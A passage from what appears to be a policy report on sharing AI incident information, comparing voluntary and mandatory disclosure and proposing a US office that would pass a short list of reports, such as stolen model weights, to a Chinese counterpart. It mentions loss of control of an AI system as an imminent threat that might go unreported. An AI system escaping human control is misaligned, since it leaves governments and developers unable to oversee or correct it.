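| UN dialogue | No | No | Yes, but only general discussion | No | No |

Only the final agreement comes close to passing all five tests, and its designers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it. Of the other systems, only the clearing house would clearly make disclosure compulsory, but it would share no information with the rival state.

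### Voluntary or mandatory

Voluntary disclosure can begin without a new law or treaty, and it sometimes reveals more than lawmakers would have thought to require, as OpenAI's and METR's accounts of the Hugging Face break-in did. It also spares engineers the fear of penalties, which can make them less candid. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks the sharing of information and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness on its agenda for the field. It covers systems run by industry, by governments, or by both.

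Companies choose what to share, which is the obvious weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 25 percent for its commitments to share information with other companies and governments, because the company wrote mostly about what it "may" do. Under its framework, xAI might notify law enforcement of even an imminent threat, such as loss of control, only if it decided this was warranted. In Ding's model, the developers with the largest lead have the most reason to stay silent.

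*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which is about insurance for AI agents, doubts that persuasion will ever get developers to share near misses that could damage their reputations. It favors some mandatory disclosure, citing the laws that made companies report data breaches. It also notes that Congress has repeatedly let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lapse. That law, which O'Brien and colleagues wanted to use as a model, protects companies that share information about cyber threats. Even a voluntary system may therefore depend on a legislature to keep it going.

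A mandatory system makes failure to report an offense. It also helps honest companies, because a developer that reports a near miss looks less careless if its competitors have to report theirs. *The Closing Window* describes mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, along with whistleblower protection, as a minimum. Without these measures, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) argues that defenders should not have to rely on what a single company volunteers, and proposes liability protection for developers that disclose.

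Whoever must report often also decides whether there is anything to report. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes that states disclose certain offensive operations involving AI, but concedes that a government could avoid this duty by never formally reaching the conclusion that triggers it. It adds that no notification rule can solve this problem on its own.

With frontier AI, the problem would arise first at the company and again in its government. Clear triggers for reporting, regular reports even when nothing has happened, auditors and whistleblowers would all reduce it.

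A domestic reporting law does not require a government to tell its rival anything, and it could make the rival more anxious. If American developers had to report every dangerous capability to Washington, Chinese officials would know that the US government was collecting ways to attack computer systems. They would know as little about these methods and their use as they do about the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026.

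The best argument for combining the two approaches is that a mandatory system gets facts out of companies, and governments can then choose to bind themselves to pass some of those facts on. The United States and Russia made this kind of commitment in New START, which they chose to sign but which then required them to send notifications.

For AI, an office like the one O'Brien and colleagues propose could receive all the reports and forward only the kinds on a short list agreed with Beijing. If thieves copied a model's weights, for example, the developer would have to tell the office within a day. The office would have to tell its Chinese counterpart when the theft happened, what kind of model it was and how network operators could recognize it. It would not share unfixed software flaws or anything about how the developer trained the model. China would need a similar office and a similar reporting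 duty for its developers. Talks of the kind Sheehan describes could cover subjects that are hard to write into a rule, such as how to test for a new danger.

Companies would still be somewhat guarded in reports that Beijing might partly see, though a short list they could read in advance would help. The office would also be an attractive target for foreign spies, so the government would have to protect it as carefully as developers protect their models.

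Neither government has publicly agreed to such a duty. They could start by voluntarily sending each other a message every three months, even if only to confirm that there was nothing to report. Without a promise to send messages, a government can hide an incident by saying nothing, but with one it would have to skip a message, which the other government would notice, or send a false one, which a whistleblower could later expose.
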